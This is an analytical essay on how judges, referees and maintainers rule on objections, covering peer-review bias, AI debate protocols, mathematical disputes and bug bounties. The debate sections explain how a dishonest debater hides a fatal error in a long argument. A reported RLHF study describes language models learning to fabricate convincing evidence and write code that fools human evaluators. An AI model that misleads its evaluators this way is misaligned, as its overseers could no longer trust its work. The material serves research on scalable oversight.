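Mahoney designed his experiment mainly to test whether referees judge the same methods more harshly when they dislike the result. He sent a fake paper to 75 referees for a journal that promoted behaviorist psychology, and 67 returned reviews. The paper tested whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them lose interest once the rewards stop, a claim that behaviorists strongly disputed. Some referees read that the rewards had worked well, and others read that they had backfired. Mahoney created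 the second version by swapping the labels and data for two of the curves on a graph, and he left the methods section unchanged.

Referees who read the welcome result rated the methods 4.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, while those who read the unwelcome result rated them 2.4. Referees who saw no results rated them 3.4. The groups were small, about a dozen referees each, and the difference between the first two was only just statistically significant.

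A mistake in the manuscript that Mahoney had not noticed provided a second test. The methods section said that eight children had been divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the referees who read the unwelcome result, 71% (10 of 14) pointed out the problem, compared with 25% (3 of 12) of those who read the welcome one. In two other groups, which saw ambiguous data, the difference was reversed. When the paper's discussion favored behaviorism, 54% noticed the mistake, compared with 29% when it didn't. Chance may explain this reversal, and it may also explain part of the first difference.

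A later experiment with more reviewers found a similar pattern. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, the orthopedic surgeon Seth Leopold and colleagues planted five errors in two versions of a fake paper that differed only in whether they reported that a treatment made a difference. Among the 210 reviewers who responded, 97% of those given the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80% of those given the other. Reviewers also rated the identical methods section higher in the positive version. Both groups missed most of the planted errors, but reviewers of the positive version found fewer, 0.41 on average compared with 0.85. These reviewers had no obvious theory to defend, so they may simply have preferred positive results.

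The size of this preference is uncertain. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* reports on a more recent experiment that found a modest effect, smaller than in most earlier work, though its reviewers may have been unusually alert to the problem. Okike, Kocher and colleagues (2008) found that the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, one of the two journals whose reviewers Leopold's team later tested, accepted studies with positive results at a similar rate to other studies. But these were real submissions, and authors may submit a study without a positive result only when it is unusually strong.

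Koehler tested prior belief more directly in 1993 by asking parapsychologists and skeptics to rate a hypothetical experiment on telepathy. The descriptions they read differed in the quality of the experiment and in whether it found evidence of telepathy. According to the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), about 74 parapsychologists and 39 skeptics responded, and both groups rated the experiment more favorably when its result matched their beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among the skeptics, but the difference was not clearly significant.

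The skeptics had a reasonable defense. If telepathy doesn't exist, an experiment that detects it has probably gone wrong somewhere, even if the description doesn't show where. It also makes sense to check surprising papers more carefully. But a flaw is just as real in a paper with an expected result, and a reviewer who checks only surprising papers will miss it.

Extra checking of opposing arguments is probably one of the main ways belief affects these judgments. In the two experiments in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, looked harder for ways to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. Doebel and Hassani (2023) found in *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* that beliefs influenced psychological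 scientists (graduate students and faculty) more than undergraduates, even though only the scientists recognized weak experimental results.

None of these researchers asked reviewers to rule on an objection. If the same habit carries over, an adjudicator who likes a paper's conclusion will look for flaws in the objection, and one who dislikes it will look for flaws in the author's reply. The first would then uphold fewer objections than the second, both valid and spurious, even though the two might be equally good at telling valid objections from spurious ones.

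### What might help

The most direct way to keep people's dislike of a result from biasing their ruling is to hide the result from them. In *Of preferences and priors*, four studies with 4,010 participants compared people who judged the quality of politically relevant research before learning its findings with people who already knew them. Political preferences and prior beliefs both biased the judgments of those who knew the findings. An editor could use the same method for many objections. For example, someone could rule on whether the two groups in the hydroxychloroquine study were comparable without knowing which group did better, or even which drug the study tested. This won't work when the objection is about the result itself, or when everyone in the field already knows the result.

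Length and order are also fairly easy to control. A shared word limit would remove most padding, although a complicated objection may need the extra words. If half of a panel reads the objection first and the other half reads the reply first, any preference for the side read first will pull votes in both directions instead of one.

The support for telling judges to concentrate on hard evidence is weak. In the detective-story experiment, judges who based their decision on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their reasoning. This is a correlation, and it comes almost entirely from one story, about a stolen necklace, in which marks in a carpet were an important clue. In that story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited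 physical evidence were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Only three judges relied on physical evidence in the two harder stories. Judges who cited physical evidence also sided with the manipulative debater 69% of the time, so relying on it didn't protect them from manipulation.

Teaching people to recognize manipulation may not help much either. Judges who said they knew the particular manipulation well were just as likely to choose the side using it. The 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it less often than the others (48% compared with 63%), but they identified it after ruling, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it. They were also no more accurate (52% compared with 51%). The true side used manipulative styles as often as the false side, so distrusting the style meant rejecting right answers as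 well as wrong ones.

Checklists have a mixed record. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues cite legal research in which checklists and similar aids made judges' decisions more consistent, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reviews 22 randomized trials of ways to improve reviewing at medical journals. In a trial with 115 papers, adding a statistician as a reviewer clearly improved the papers' quality, while suggesting a reporting checklist to the reviewers had no clear effect. If the same is true of disputes, choosing a judge who knows the statistics would help more than providing a checklist.

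At ICML 2020, another large machine-learning conference, senior reviewers rated the reviews of specially recruited and trained newcomers higher than those of regular reviewers. But the organizers had also selected these newcomers, so training may not explain the higher ratings. Goldberg and colleagues also raised ratings of this kind by adding empty text to reviews. Planted errors give a better test of whether training works, but only 2 of the 22 medical trials used manuscripts that contained them.

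## Convincing arguments that were wrong

Padding and jargon work best on a judge who isn't paying close attention to the content. But a judge who ignores style and checks each step can also go wrong, because a long argument can reach a false conclusion even when nearly every step is true. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes this problem arising in tests of debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges.

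The researchers wanted judges who could follow an argument but couldn't solve the problems alone, so they chose people who passed a short test of critical reasoning and got at least one easy physics question wrong. In early versions of the debates, a dishonest debater could dodge questions, or use an ambiguous word and decide later what it had meant. The researchers found rules to deal with these tricks, but none that dealt with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither the opponent nor the judge can feasibly locate.

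### How to hide an error

Suppose a debater has to defend a false conclusion, F. The debater picks a statement A that nobody present can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false, and then makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together, these claims prove F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be wrong. It is claim 2 if A is true and claim 1 if A is false. The opponent can be certain that there is a mistake and still have only a 50% chance of attacking the false claim.

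The debater then defends each claim in the same way, with a new statement that nobody can settle. That makes four claims, exactly one of which is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and 127 are true. The physics debates were less mechanical. The dishonest debater looked for subclaims that an honest debater might also make and that had about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer was wrong. After enough of these subclaims, the debater was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support almost any answer.

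If an argument has 100 steps and nobody can tell which one is wrong, even an opponent who knows the conclusion is false can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 90% chance of finding no error.

An honest argument of the same length can look just like this. Its opponent insists that it contains a mistake but can't say where, and every step the judge checks is sound. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to have one wrong step or none, then checks some steps at random and finds no mistake.

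| Steps checked, all sound | Chance that the argument still has a wrong step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 0% |

The judge has to check nearly every step to rule with much confidence. If the objection is simply that the argument contains an error, a judge who can check only ten steps has a discrimination (J) of at most 0.1. Those ten steps will include the error in one flawed argument out of ten, and in the other nine, the judge sees exactly the same evidence as in a sound argument.

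An honest debater can sometimes counter a convincing but wrong argument by persuading the judge that the opponent would have found any error in the honest side's case. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that isn't prime but that nobody had factored. The honest side uses a standard test to show that the number isn't prime, and proves that the test works. The dishonest side picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this to fool a judge, because the honest side can explain that checking a proof is far easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is much stronger evidence than failing to find a factor.

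In the physics debates, the honest and dishonest arguments had no such obvious difference. The honest arguments were also long, and each already had around 30 statements when less than half of it had been written out. When the two sides reached a statement simple enough to judge, they often barely disagreed about it. At most, one side gave a statement a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a statement to favor the honest side, and few people can judge probabilities that finely.

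Barnes and Christiano published examples but did not count how often judges were fooled, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. They could build a convincing but wrong argument for every physics question they had been studying. This is good evidence that the problem is real, but not much evidence of how common it is in ordinary disputes. An honest mistake in a long proof can put the critic and the judge in the same position as a dishonest argument would.

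### Estimating instead of finding

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes the best-developed response to this problem. In its procedure, the opponent no longer has to find the error and only has to say how likely each step is to be right.

1. One AI system, the prover, answers a question and breaks its argument into a few subclaims.
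2. The other, the estimator, puts a probability on each subclaim.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that subclaim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left directly.

If the prover says a probability p is too low, the prover's reward is 1 − p when the subclaim is true and −p when it is false. If the prover says p is too high, the signs reverse. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Until the last round, the estimator's probabilities for the smaller subclaims replace the truth in this calculation, so an estimator with inconsistent probabilities also loses.

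Suppose the estimator gives every step of the flawed 100-step argument a 99% chance of being right. A prover who doesn't know where the flaw is picks a step and says that 99% is too low. The prover gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other one, which averages out to exactly zero. The estimator has neutralized the argument without finding the flaw. (In practice, the prover would have to arrange the 100 steps in small groups, because the computing power the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round.)

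If all 100 steps are sound and the estimator still gives 99%, the prover gains 0.01 every time. This gain is the only difference between the honest argument and the flawed one, and detecting it would take a great many debates. The procedure is therefore useful only for arguments that don't depend too heavily on any one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

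In one of their examples, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most studies do. Here ρ is 4, so if each study has a 1% chance of being critically flawed, there is at most a 4% chance that the answer would change. For a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% chance of error in each step can make failure certain. The procedure then saves little compared with checking every step.

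The prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it relies on. That excludes an expert who knows the answer from long experience but can't break it down into steps. The human judge must be right about the small claims at the end, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors as an unsolved problem.

When the only available argument is unstable, the procedure rejects it even if it is correct. It would therefore uphold a complaint against some sound work that there is an error somewhere, because it can't distinguish that work from flawed work. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one bad step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check proofs instead.

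Their theorem is about rewards averaged over many questions. It shows that AI systems trained this way would learn to answer correctly in most cases, but an editor settling a single dispute has nothing to average over. An earlier version of the paper itself had an error in its main result, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed it.

### Answers trained to win approval

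A wrong answer can become more convincing without anyone intending it to mislead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an AI model to give answers that people rate highly, usually by training a second model to predict the ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to spot. It used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs.

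Thirty-five freelancers evaluated answers about the passages, and ten engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. They judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten minutes for each program, and could run the programs on their own tests. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with ratings from a similar task and once with general ratings of chatbot answers.

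| | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after | Share of all judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from a similar task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. In the first row of the table, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

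The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes.

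In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised a serious objection to the experiment. They found that its code cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length before giving them to the model. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers was not given the passage. Under these conditions, a model can still learn to write convincing answers but has almost no way to learn to write correct ones.

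Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying near 50%. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. When they shortened the passages again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose, so the shortened passages alone don't explain the original result. They also found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

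According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the limited information was deliberate. The paper doesn't mention this, and the conference that published it has also published the objection. The objection seems valid for the question-answering experiments. It weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, although Chandna and colleagues still think the general risk is real. The evaluators' mistakes are harder to dismiss, because people accepted many more wrong answers from the models, whatever caused the models to write as they did.

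These evaluators also had to find the errors themselves, without a critic's help, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how they would have ruled if someone had pointed out an invented quotation.

### A counterexample that named no mistake

Mathematicians can miss an error in a proof for years. Around 1990, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem connecting two kinds of mathematical object, ∞-groupoids and homotopy types. In October 1998, Carlos Simpson posted a paper with a counterexample, implying that the theorem was false.

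Simpson was right, but Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, did not accept this until autumn 2013. In the lecture slides *Univalent Foundations*, Voevodsky (2014) explains why it took 15 years. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Simpson couldn't show where their proof went wrong, so the mistake might have been in his counterexample. Kapranov and Voevodsky also had strong reputations by then. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky now carries a warning that the theorem is false.

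This case is much like an obfuscated argument, except that everyone involved was honest. Two technical arguments contradicted each other, so at least one contained an error, but nobody had found it. Because Voevodsky was a party to the dispute, the case is better evidence of how people judge criticism of their own work than of how an independent adjudicator would have ruled.

According to Voevodsky, Simpson's paper created enough doubt that other mathematicians stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged its authors. They behaved rather like the estimator in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' procedure, lowering their confidence without finding the flaw. This protected their own work but left the dispute unsettled.

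A criticism is probably easier to judge when it names the mistake. Voevodsky describes an influential 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch. Andrei Suslin soon found an error in its proof of Lemma 1.1, and nobody could repair the proof, which left almost all of the paper's claims without support. The correction was harder to judge than Suslin's objection. It was made public in 1993 and replaced one paragraph with 30 pages of complex argument, which mathematicians took many more years to accept.

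Voevodsky also found a mistake in a key lemma of another of his own papers. From 1993 onward, several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing the mistake. He found it in 1999 or 2000, when he was lecturing on the paper and the mathematician Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. Voevodsky's explanation is that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) similarly describes researchers relying on familiar authors and trusted journals because no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on.

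### The abc dispute

In the dispute over the abc conjecture, the critics named the step they thought was wrong, but that didn't settle the dispute. The conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The conjecture is that c is only rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. In 1 + 8 = 9, for example, those primes are 2 and 3, so the product is 6, which is smaller than c.

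In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, about 500 pages long and based on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory. After talks with Mochizuki in Kyoto in 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix wrote a report arguing that the proof had a serious gap. The dispute centers on Corollary 3.12, from which the conjecture would follow. The mathematics wiki nLab treats the matter as closed and says Scholze and Stix showed that the proof of the corollary is incorrect.

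Mochizuki and his supporters reply that the critics missed the theory's logical structure, according to a report by the LANA Project (2026), a Japanese effort to translate the theory into a form that a computer can check. A journal published the proof despite the objection. Outsiders had a reason to discount that decision because the journal belongs to the institute where Mochizuki is a professor, as Lenz's *Has the ABC conjecture been proven?* points out. The LANA report found that the two sides had no shared understanding as of autumn 2025.

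Pointing to a specific step settles a dispute only if both sides agree on what the step says. Scholze and Stix believed they had found a gap in the argument, while Mochizuki believed they had misunderstood it. To decide between them, an adjudicator would have had to learn the theory, which few people had done. The LANA report says that many third parties had no version of either side's claims that was clear enough to verify for themselves. Most outsiders could therefore go only by the reputations of the people involved.

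A computer could provide a more neutral ruling by checking every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) outlines in Lean the argument leading to Corollary 3.12, but does not yet give a full proof. In July 2026, the LANA Project was still reporting on unresolved issues (ZEN University, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory*, 2026). A complete Lean proof would show that the objection was wrong, at least about that version of the argument. Failure to produce one would be much weaker evidence that the objection was right, because translating a difficult theory into Lean takes a lot of work even when the theory is correct.

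The conjecture's status may soon no longer depend on this dispute. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in December 2026 that they and a colleague had proved it with extensive help from the company's AI model Claude. According to Hunt's *Levent Alpöge* (2026), the release included 41 files that state the results in Lean but don't yet contain complete proofs. Even a fully checked proof would not settle whether Mochizuki's original argument was sound, just as later trials did not settle the objection to the hydroxychloroquine paper's control group.

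### Disputes that nobody settles

We know that Voevodsky was wrong to dismiss Simpson's objection only because Voevodsky eventually said so. If neither author had returned to the question, it might still look like an unresolved disagreement between experts. Other valid objections have presumably been dismissed in the same way and then forgotten. Some authors have presumably also given in to mistaken objections and abandoned sound work.

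The disputes that get settled are not typical, because people keep returning to famous results and some errors are much easier to demonstrate than others. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. By mid-November, a sign error had led to the retraction of three of the papers without Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). That is fewer than one in 100 of the papers without code, but it counts only errors that someone had found and demonstrated within about a month. Sign errors are among the easiest to demonstrate, and a flaw like the one in Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, if one of the other papers has one, could take far longer to find.

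Settled disputes can also make adjudicators look worse than they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rulings are wrong. Later researchers revisit 20% of the wrong rulings, because these keep causing trouble, but only 1% of the right ones. They will reexamine 20 wrong rulings and 9 right ones, so more than two-thirds of the reexamined rulings will be wrong, compared with 10% of all rulings. If researchers instead stopped looking once an expert had rejected an objection, the disputes with known outcomes would make adjudicators look better than they are.

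Cases like Simpson's therefore can't be used to estimate sensitivity or the false-upholding rate. Those estimates need a set of questions that someone chose before knowing which answers would turn out to be wrong. The cases do show that even some of the best mathematicians can make a particular kind of mistake, and sometimes why.

### When the experts' answer was wrong

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists in each area for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. They gave the problems to several AI systems and compared the final answers with the specialists' answers. The answers were mostly numbers that would be very hard to guess.

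OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have gotten several of the problems wrong. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected them, Astra's answers to those problems were all right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

If the researchers had trusted the answer key, they would have upheld several invalid objections to Astra's work. They were in a good position to correct the mistake because the specialists were available and willing to recheck their calculations, and the two sides could compare numerical answers. In First Proof, a similar exercise in mathematics, people assess whole proofs instead of final answers, so they can disagree about any step.

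The researchers' way of finding these errors could miss some, though, because people have a reason to recheck a solution when its answer differs from a strong AI system's, but not when the two match. If Astra and a specialist made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct. This is probably rare when answers are hard to guess, but it could happen if both relied on the same faulty formula from the literature.

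As AI systems improve, a disagreement with an expert becomes weaker evidence that the AI is wrong. Suppose experts' solutions are wrong 8% of the time, an AI system's are wrong 2% of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is wrong, the expert is wrong about four times out of five. An adjudicator who always sided with the expert would be wrong in most of these disputes, even though the expert is right 92% of the time overall.

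Mistakes in an answer key also distort measurements of the adjudicators themselves. If half of the objections in a study are valid and the key mislabels a share e of them at random, an adjudicator's measured J is

measured J = (1 − 2e) × true J

With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect adjudicator would appear to have a J of only 0.8. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates had a measured J of 0.68, which would correspond to a true J of about 0.8 if 7.5% of the official answers were wrong, about the most that the researchers' own estimate allows. Wrong labels can also make the measured J too high. When the adjudicator and the person who wrote the key share a mistaken belief, the adjudicator's error counts as a correct ruling.

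## How wrong rulings change what a critic gains

Some critics earn money or credit whenever an adjudicator upholds their objections, so they have a reason to consider the adjudicator's mistakes before filing. They may find it worthwhile to file spurious objections if these often succeed, and may not find it worthwhile to look for real errors if valid objections often fail. An adjudicator's accuracy therefore affects which objections critics file, as well as how those objections are decided.

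### When it pays to object

Suppose a critic thinks that an objection is valid with probability v. The adjudicator upholds valid objections at the rate s and spurious ones at the rate f, so the chance of success is

P = s·v + f·(1 − v) = f + J·v

The critic receives a reward R if the adjudicator upholds the objection and loses L if the adjudicator rejects it. The loss might be a fine or some reputation. Preparing and filing the objection costs c either way. The critic's expected gain is then

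R·P − L·(1 − P) − c = (R + L)·P − L − c

Filing pays when P is at least

T = (L + c) / (R + L)

Critics have an incentive to file honestly only if f is below T and s is above T. If f is above T, they gain by filing objections they know are false, and if s is below T, they don't gain even by filing objections they know are valid.

In this example, the reward is 1, the filing cost is 0.1, and the adjudicator again has s = 0.8 and f = 0.2. Without a penalty, T is 0.1, and the critic files everything, because even an objection the critic knows is false succeeds one time in five and earns 0.1 on average after the filing cost. With a penalty of 1, T rises to 0.55, and the critic files only when v is at least (0.55 − 0.2) / 0.6, or about 0.58. The table compares this adjudicator with a worse one.

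| Penalty, L | Threshold, T | Critic files if v is at least (s = 0.8, f = 0.2) | Critic files if v is at least (s = 0.6, f = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | Files everything | Files everything |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.13 | Files everything |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.83 | Files nothing |
| 4 | 0.82 | Files nothing | Files nothing |

The penalty also deters some critics who are right. With a penalty of 1, a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that a proof has a fatal flaw won't raise it, whichever of the two adjudicators would rule on it. Losing such criticisms may be acceptable for a minor lemma, but probably not for pacemaker software.

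For the penalty to deter known falsehoods without deterring known truths, L has to lie between

(f·R − c) / (1 − f) and (s·R − c) / (1 − s)

The penalty can range from 0.125 to 3.5 for the better adjudicator and from 0.5 to 1.25 for the worse one. The range disappears when J is zero. A penalty can easily fall outside a narrow range, because whoever sets it rarely knows s and f precisely.

The same penalty also applies to critics who spend very different amounts on an objection, and it can deter a careful critic while someone who spends little still files. Suppose L is 1 and the worse adjudicator is ruling. A person who spends 0.3 on preparing an objection needs a 65% chance of success, but even an objection that is certainly valid has only a 60% chance, so this person never files. Someone who has an AI system write the objection for 0.01 files whenever v is above about 0.53.

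Adjudicators with the same J can need very different penalties, as the lenient adjudicator (s = 0.95, f = 0.35) and the strict one (s = 0.65, f = 0.05) from the earlier example show. The lenient one needs a penalty of at least 0.38 to make knowingly false objections unprofitable, but honest critics will tolerate one as high as 17. The strict one needs no penalty, because filing already costs more than a false objection earns, and anything above about 1.6 drives honest critics away. The scientists who rated criticisms of *Nature*-family papers look more like the lenient adjudicator. If 80% of those criticisms were valid, the penalty would have to be slightly larger than the reward.

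### Checking an objection or dressing it up

A critic can improve an objection's chances by making it more likely to be true or by making it more convincing. Suppose extra work raises v by an amount Δ. A critic who files the objection then gains an extra

(R + L) · J · Δ

With a J of 0.6, making an objection 10 percentage points more likely to be valid makes it 6 points more likely to succeed. The same improvement adds 2 points with a J of 0.2 and nothing with a J of zero.

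If the critic knows that the objection is false and rewrites it to raise the adjudicator's chance of upholding it by δ, the gain is (R + L) · δ, which doesn't depend on J. So as adjudicators get worse at telling valid objections from spurious ones, careful work becomes less valuable to the critic, while persuasive writing stays as valuable as before. Larger rewards and penalties don't help, because they multiply both gains equally.

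In the detective-story debates, manipulative styles moved rulings by 8.6 points toward the side that used them. If J is 0.6, a shift of that size would help a critic as much as making the objection 14 points more likely to be valid. If J is 0.2, the equivalent increase would be 43 points. The effect is probably smaller in technical disputes, but an AI system can add jargon with almost no effort, while a person may need days to check an argument.

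Checking also helps the critic decide which objections not to file. Suppose 30% of a critic's objections are valid and the penalty is 1. With the better adjudicator, an unchecked objection loses 0.34 on average, so the critic files none. If a check reveals which objections are valid, the critic can file only those and gain an average of 0.5 on each. Because 30% are valid, the check is worth 0.15 per objection checked. With the worse adjudicator, it is worth only 0.03.

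Without a penalty, such a check is worth nothing before either of them. The critic would file the objection whatever the check found.

### What the law can and can't teach here

Economists who study courts have worked on a close relative of this problem. Polinsky and Shavell (1989), in *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law*, analyzed what courts' mistakes do to people's reasons for obeying the law. The basic argument is short. Someone who breaks a rule gains b. Courts impose a fine F on guilty people with probability s and on innocent people with probability f. Breaking the rule is worth b − s·F, and obeying it is worth −f·F, so people obey when

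b < (s − f) · F = J · F

Both kinds of mistake weaken the incentive to obey, because letting the guilty off lowers the expected fine for breaking the rule and fining the innocent raises the expected fine for obeying it. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) treats accuracy as one of several ways to deter people, alongside tougher sanctions and more enforcement. In the formula, doubling the fine makes up for halving J.

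This also holds for a critic who will file something and is choosing between a valid objection and a spurious one. The valid one is worth (R + L) · J more, so higher stakes can compensate for a less accurate adjudicator. It doesn't hold for the decision whether to file at all. A driver who obeys the speed limit can be sure of avoiding a wrongful fine only by giving up driving, whereas a critic can avoid every penalty by saying nothing, and often has little reason to speak. In this respect a critic is more like someone deciding whether to sue than someone deciding whether to break the law.

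Authors are in roughly the same position as legal defendants. Inaccurate rulings reduce the advantage a careful author has over a careless one, because some valid objections to careless work fail and some spurious objections to careful work succeed.

The formula also assumes that people either obey or don't. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) treats this yes-or-no case separately, since many legal rules are about how much care to take. When such a rule sets a vague standard, people may take too much care, because each extra precaution makes a finding against them a little less likely. Critics could respond to an unpredictable adjudicator in the same way, by adding documentation that nobody needs.

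### Bounties with nothing to lose

Many bug bounties pay for valid reports and charge nothing for invalid ones, so the threshold T is c/R. If a bounty pays $1,000 and a report takes $5 worth of effort, filing is profitable whenever the chance of success is above 1 in 200. This would be true even if the adjudicator never made a mistake, because a report's chance of being upheld would then equal its chance of being valid. Receiving many invalid reports is therefore not good evidence of inaccurate rulings.

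The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet with billions of installed copies, dealt with such a flood in 2025. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, first tried to deter bad reports. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he added a form on which people had to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting to it. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. A critic who can do that can't lose more than the old account was worth, so L can't be large. Public shaming worked to some degree. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

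In *High-Quality Chaos*, written in April 2026, Stenberg reported that maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. By October, invented reports had practically disappeared, according to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), although every recent report had involved AI.

This fits the model, in which a lower reward raises T and screens out doubtful reports, but it may also be because AI systems were getting much better at finding real flaws. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which a lower reward can't explain. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same rise in good reports, and it's unlikely that all of those projects had recently stopped paying for reports.

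Google's experience suggests that money still mattered. In October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. The submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. So better AI systems had not ended invalid reports at a program that paid for valid ones. However, Google's software and reporters differ from curl's in other ways too, and "many" doesn't specify what share of the submissions was invalid. Curl probably benefited both from ending its bounty and from better tools.

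### Real bugs and rejected claims

The share of reports that a program rejects depends heavily on what it asks of them. In November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from a scanning service run by Anthropic. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
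| Completely wrong | 1 |

(The last report had the matter backwards. Its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.)

The service correctly identified a problem in 41 of 45 reports (91%), but a vulnerability in only 11%. Someone who saw only the second figure would think it was a terrible critic. Among the other reports curl received earlier in 2026, about 43% were ordinary bugs and 15% to 16% were vulnerabilities, so roughly two in five were neither.

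The maintainers had also raised their standard for the lowest grade of vulnerability, and now classed more far-fetched dangers as ordinary bugs. They had good reason to, because a new vulnerability can send security teams around the world to install an update. But the maintainers also wrote the program they were ruling on, and they raised the standard while struggling with the number of reports. A critic with a borderline case is now less likely to succeed than a year earlier, even if the maintainers apply their own standard as accurately as ever.

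AI systems now often supply a working demonstration of the bug they report. A maintainer can run it, so ruling on whether the bug exists is probably easier than ruling on most scientific criticisms. Deciding whether the bug is a vulnerability takes more judgment, and Stenberg finds both AI systems and people bad at it.

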